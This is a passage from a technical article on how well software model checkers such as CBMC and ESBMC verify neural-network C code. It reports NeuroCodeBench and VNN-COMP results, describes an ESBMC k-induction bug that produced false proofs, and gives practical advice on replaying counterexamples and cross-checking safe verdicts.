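With the models, wrong verdicts fell from 225 to 95 with MUSL and 103 with CORE-MATH, while right verdicts fell from 793 to 716 and 718. The study's summary reports no visible improvement, which is true of the right verdicts but not of the wrong ones. The drop in wrong verdicts was large for CBMC and Pinaka. With MUSL, CBMC's false alarms fell from 121 to 25, and it lost only 17 right verdicts. Most of the remaining 25 are probably the 24 on Boolean-formula networks, which have no missing function to supply.

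The models made the results of other tools worse. PeSCo's wrong verdicts rose from 10 to 45, including 27 false proofs. UAutomizer and DIVINE returned "unknown" for every task, even those that never call a maths function. UAutomizer stopped when it reached operations in the added code that it does not support. ESBMC already uses parts of MUSL internally, so the extra copy mostly gave it more code to analyse. ESBMC also produced three false alarms, which the researchers exposed by running the counterexamples.

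CBMC users whose networks need `expf` or `tanhf` should therefore supply the code for those functions, preferably the code that runs on the device. With another checker, it makes sense to try a few functions with known properties first.

### How large a network can be

The next table lists the results by group. Its second column gives the share of tasks that the average checker decided correctly without operational models.

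| Tasks about | Average, right | CBMC right | CBMC wrong | ESBMC right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single layers (86) | 42% | 69 | 7 | 72 |
| Activation functions (57) | 25% | 23 | 33 | 27 |
| Maths functions (58) | 16% | 22 | 33 | 25 |
| Lipschitz-bounded networks (108) | 9.8% | 55 | 0 | 16 |
| Boolean-formula networks (96) | 7.6% | 41 | 24 | 16 |
| Polynomial networks (96) | 6.6% | 45 | 0 | 6 |
| Hopfield networks (80) | 5.9% | 36 | 24 | 0 |
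| Reinforcement learning networks (296) | 3% | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability density networks (35) | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Single layers were easier for the checkers than single functions because fewer single-layer tasks call the maths library (44%, compared with 77% of activation-function tasks and all maths-function tasks). On whole networks, the checkers' average drops below 10%. The last two groups contain the most realistic networks, with two or three hidden layers of 32 to 256 neurons, and only CBMC decided any of those tasks.

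The Lipschitz-bounded networks have two hidden layers of equal width, from 4 to 24 neurons, with 18 tasks at each width. ESBMC decided 10 tasks at width 4. At the five larger widths it decided 6 of 90, and all 6 were unsafe. It therefore proved true bounds in this group only for networks with four neurons in each hidden layer, which have at most 77 parameters by the formula in the study.

ESBMC did better on the networks built from Boolean formulas. It decided all 12 tasks with five variables, including a safe one with 40 hidden neurons, and 4 of the 12 with eight variables. These networks have only one hidden layer and small whole-number weights, which may make them easier to check. On the networks with more than 6,000 parameters, ESBMC used almost no memory before it ran out of time. Manino and colleagues think it was still executing the program symbolically and had not yet reached the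 solver.

These results use a 15-minute limit, and an engineer with one controller to check can wait longer. CBMC needed more than an hour for some queries about CERN's cooling-tower network, which has only 32 hidden neurons. But the number of cases can double with every ReLU, so a checker given ten times as long may handle only a slightly larger network.

### Why unsafe tasks are easier

A solver can refute a false bound by finding one input that violates it, but to prove a true bound it has to rule out every such input. CBMC gave 305 correct verdicts on unsafe tasks and 66 on safe ones, which fits this difference, although the first number is inflated because CBMC tends to answer "unsafe". ESBMC's results are better evidence because it raised no false alarms. On the Boolean-formula networks, it took considerably longer on safe tasks than on unsafe ones, and the safe tasks were the first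 to time out as the networks grew.

Checkers can also have more trouble when the bound is close to the true maximum. In the running example, the bound out ≤ 4 fails on an eighth of the square, while out ≤ 4.9999 fails on about a billionth of it, so there are far fewer solutions for a solver to find. Among the Lipschitz-bounded networks, ESBMC decided only one of the 36 tasks closest to the threshold between true and false bounds. The polynomial networks showed no such effect, but ESBMC decided only six tasks in that group, too few to be conclusive. If a proof times out, a looser bound is easy to try.

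The overall success rates overstate the chance of proving a bound. Only a third of the correct verdicts in the experiment were "safe", and many of those were about single functions or layers.

### Dedicated network verifiers

Tools built only for neural networks handle far larger ones. They compete every year in VNN-COMP, which held its seventh edition in Lisbon in 2026, again with standard file formats and with the organisers running all tools, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. For the year before, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, give these results for the main track:

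| Verifier | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,493 | 1,082 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,382 | 1,055 | 5 |
| PyRAT | 1,074 | 1,018 | 0 |
| CORA | 926 | 946 | 2 |
| nnenum | 810 | 786 | 0 |
| NNV | 747 | 354 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 1,122 | 317 | 55 |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, passes linear bounds through the network on a graphics processor. When the bounds are too loose, it splits the problem into cases. The main track included image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters and a time limit of 100 seconds per property. The software checkers in NeuroCodeBench had nine times as much processor time, and most of their networks were thousands of times smaller.

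Two groups of tasks, the reinforcement learning and probability density networks, allow a more direct comparison with dedicated verifiers because Manino and colleagues took them from VNN-COMP 2022. Dedicated verifiers had already decided all 331 properties in these groups, and the labels come from their results. Among the eight software checkers, CBMC decided 80 of the properties, and the other seven decided none of the rest.

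Most of the dedicated verifiers, however, analyze the network using real-number arithmetic, so they don't have to work through every rounding step, and their verdicts do not cover the C code.

Rounding still affected the competition in 2025, when the organisers found counterexamples that broke a property on one machine but not on another. They scored the results twice, first counting only exact violations and then allowing a tolerance of one millionth. The second method accepts more counterexamples, and each extra one can cause another tool's claimed proof to be counted as wrong. With the tolerance, NeuralSAT's wrong results rose from 5 to 17, CORA's from 2 to 20 and NNV's from 0 to 19. α,β-CROWN had none under either method.

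Zero wrong answers in this competition is weaker evidence than zero wrong answers in NeuroCodeBench. Nobody knows the right answer for most of the competition's properties, so a false proof goes unnoticed unless some tool finds a counterexample. Kaulen and colleagues included two benchmarks to address this. One uses networks built from Boolean formulas, as NeuroCodeBench does. In the other, every property has a hidden counterexample that ordinary search methods rarely find. The organisers plan to look into scoring such benchmarks against the known answers. In the longer term, they want verifiers to output a proof that a separate program can check.

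### One checker from 2018 to 2026

Manino and colleagues also ran archived versions of ESBMC on the 912 tasks, one for each year's competition.

| Version | Right | Wrong: safe | Wrong: unsafe | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 110 | 10 | 73 | 719 |
| 2019 | 170 | 34 | 89 | 619 |
| 2020 | 166 | 34 | 89 | 623 |
| 2021 | 211 | 34 | 81 | 586 |
| 2022 | 421 | 234 | 81 | 176 |
| 2023 | 436 | 210 | 85 | 181 |
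| 2024 | 162 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| 2025 | 231 | 10 | 0 | 671 |
| 2026 | 114 | 0 | 0 | 798 |

In 2022 the number of correct verdicts doubled, and the number of false proofs rose from 34 to 234. The rise in false proofs was caused by a bug in ESBMC's k-induction, a method for proving that a loop is safe for any number of passes. The method checks that the first k passes contain no violation, and then that any k passes without a violation are followed by another pass without one. If the second check has a mistake, the method can "prove" a false claim.

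The 2023 version of ESBMC reported 345 of the 450 safe tasks as safe, but also 210 of the 462 unsafe ones. After the developers fixed the bug, correct safe verdicts fell to 76, so many of the earlier ones had probably been right by accident. ESBMC had competed in SV-COMP with this bug, and nobody noticed it until the first NeuroCodeBench appeared. The bug does not explain the 85 false alarms in 2023, since earlier versions gave about as many. The false alarms also disappeared in 2024, after the developers turned their attention to floating-point programs.

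Other tools also improved between 2023 and 2024. SV-COMP lets participants see the tasks and fix their tools before the final run, and several developers told Manino and colleagues that they had fixed wrong results in response to the benchmark. Developers therefore prepared the 2024 versions with access to two thirds of the tasks in NeuroCodeBench 2.0, and these versions may do worse on a network their developers have never seen.

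Progress since then has been uneven. The 2025 version gave 231 right verdicts but again produced false proofs, ten in all. The 2026 version gave no wrong verdicts but only 114 right ones, about as many as in 2018. A program that one version reports as safe may therefore get a different verdict from the next.

The official SV-COMP results for 2026 are weak evidence of how well checkers handle neural networks, because they combine neural network programs with other programs. SV-COMP's *Benchmark Verification Tasks* page lists the neural network programs under floating-point programs, along with several other collections. ESBMC has the highest score in this category, with 1,009 of 2,371 possible points, and CBMC has −785 (SV-COMP, 2026). According to Beyer and Strejček, a checker loses 16 points for a false alarm and 32 for a false proof, so CBMC must have given at least 25 wrong verdicts. CBMC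 had no active team that year. The category has only 429 unsafe tasks, fewer than the 462 in NeuroCodeBench 2.0, so it cannot contain the whole benchmark.

### Replaying a counterexample

An unsafe verdict is easy to test. The user copies the input values into an ordinary program, compiles it and runs it. For the false bound out ≤ 4 and the counterexample (1, 1), that program is:

```c
#include <stdio.h>
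/* network() as before */

int main(void)
{
    volatile float x = 1.0f;
    volatile float y = 1.0f;
    float out = network(x, y);
    printf("%.9g\n", out);
    return !(out >= 0.0f && out <= 4.0f);
}
```

The program prints 5 and returns 1, which confirms the violation. The keyword `volatile` stops the compiler from computing the result at compile time. Input values need nine significant digits, because a shorter decimal may convert to a neighbouring `float` that does not break the bound. The compiler options and maths library should match the device's, and the inputs should satisfy the harness's assumptions.

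If the program does not break the bound, the counterexample is false, but the unsafe verdict counts as inconclusive because the assertion may still fail for another input. Comparing the checker's trace with the values in the running program shows where they first differ. If that is at a call to `expf`, the checker needs an operational model of that function. If they differ in the last digit of a sum, the compiler has probably fused or reordered some operations, as with the robot network's counterexamples that failed in C.

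In the study, only CBMC and ESBMC printed a full trace for every unsafe verdict. Pinaka printed none, so only the benchmark's labels could separate its 71 real violations from its 82 false alarms. With CBMC's traces, a user can discard false alarms in seconds, which makes the tool more useful than its error rate suggests.

### Cross-checking a safe verdict

A safe verdict doesn't come with an input that can be run to check it. For many kinds of program, SV-COMP accepts a safe verdict only if the checker also writes a correctness witness, a file with hints about its proof, and another tool confirms it. Beyer and Strejček list floating-point programs among the categories with no supported format for such witnesses, so the competition can only compare those verdicts with each program's label, which a new network doesn't have.

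The best substitute is a second checker that works differently. Agreement means less if the two tools share code. PeSCo runs CPAchecker's analyses, and ESBMC was originally built on CBMC's front end, so one bug could affect both tools in either pair. A bounded model checker and a dedicated network verifier have much less in common. The network verifier's answer applies to real-number arithmetic, so the user has to add the rounding margin from the previous section to the bound before comparing the two results.

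Searching for a violation is another test that takes little computation. SobolBox, which came last in VNN-COMP 2025, spreads sample points evenly over the input region and then improves the most extreme ones step by step. It found 317 counterexamples on nine benchmarks without a graphics processor. When it found none, it could still report that the property held, and its wrong results rose to 437 under the tolerant rule. Such a search can disprove a safe verdict but not confirm it. The search should also include the corners of the region. In the networks built from Boolean formulas, where PeSCo gave its false proofs, the violations lie at corners, and random fractions would almost never hit them. With five inputs, there are only 32 corners to try.

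It also helps to run a few small programs with known answers after every update of the checker. The running network provides two, since out ≤ 5 must be safe and out ≤ 4 unsafe, and NeuroCodeBench provides hundreds more. The most useful programs resemble the network being checked, with the same activation functions and code generator, and include bounds that are false by a small margin. A version of ESBMC that declared 210 unsafe programs safe would probably have failed such a test.
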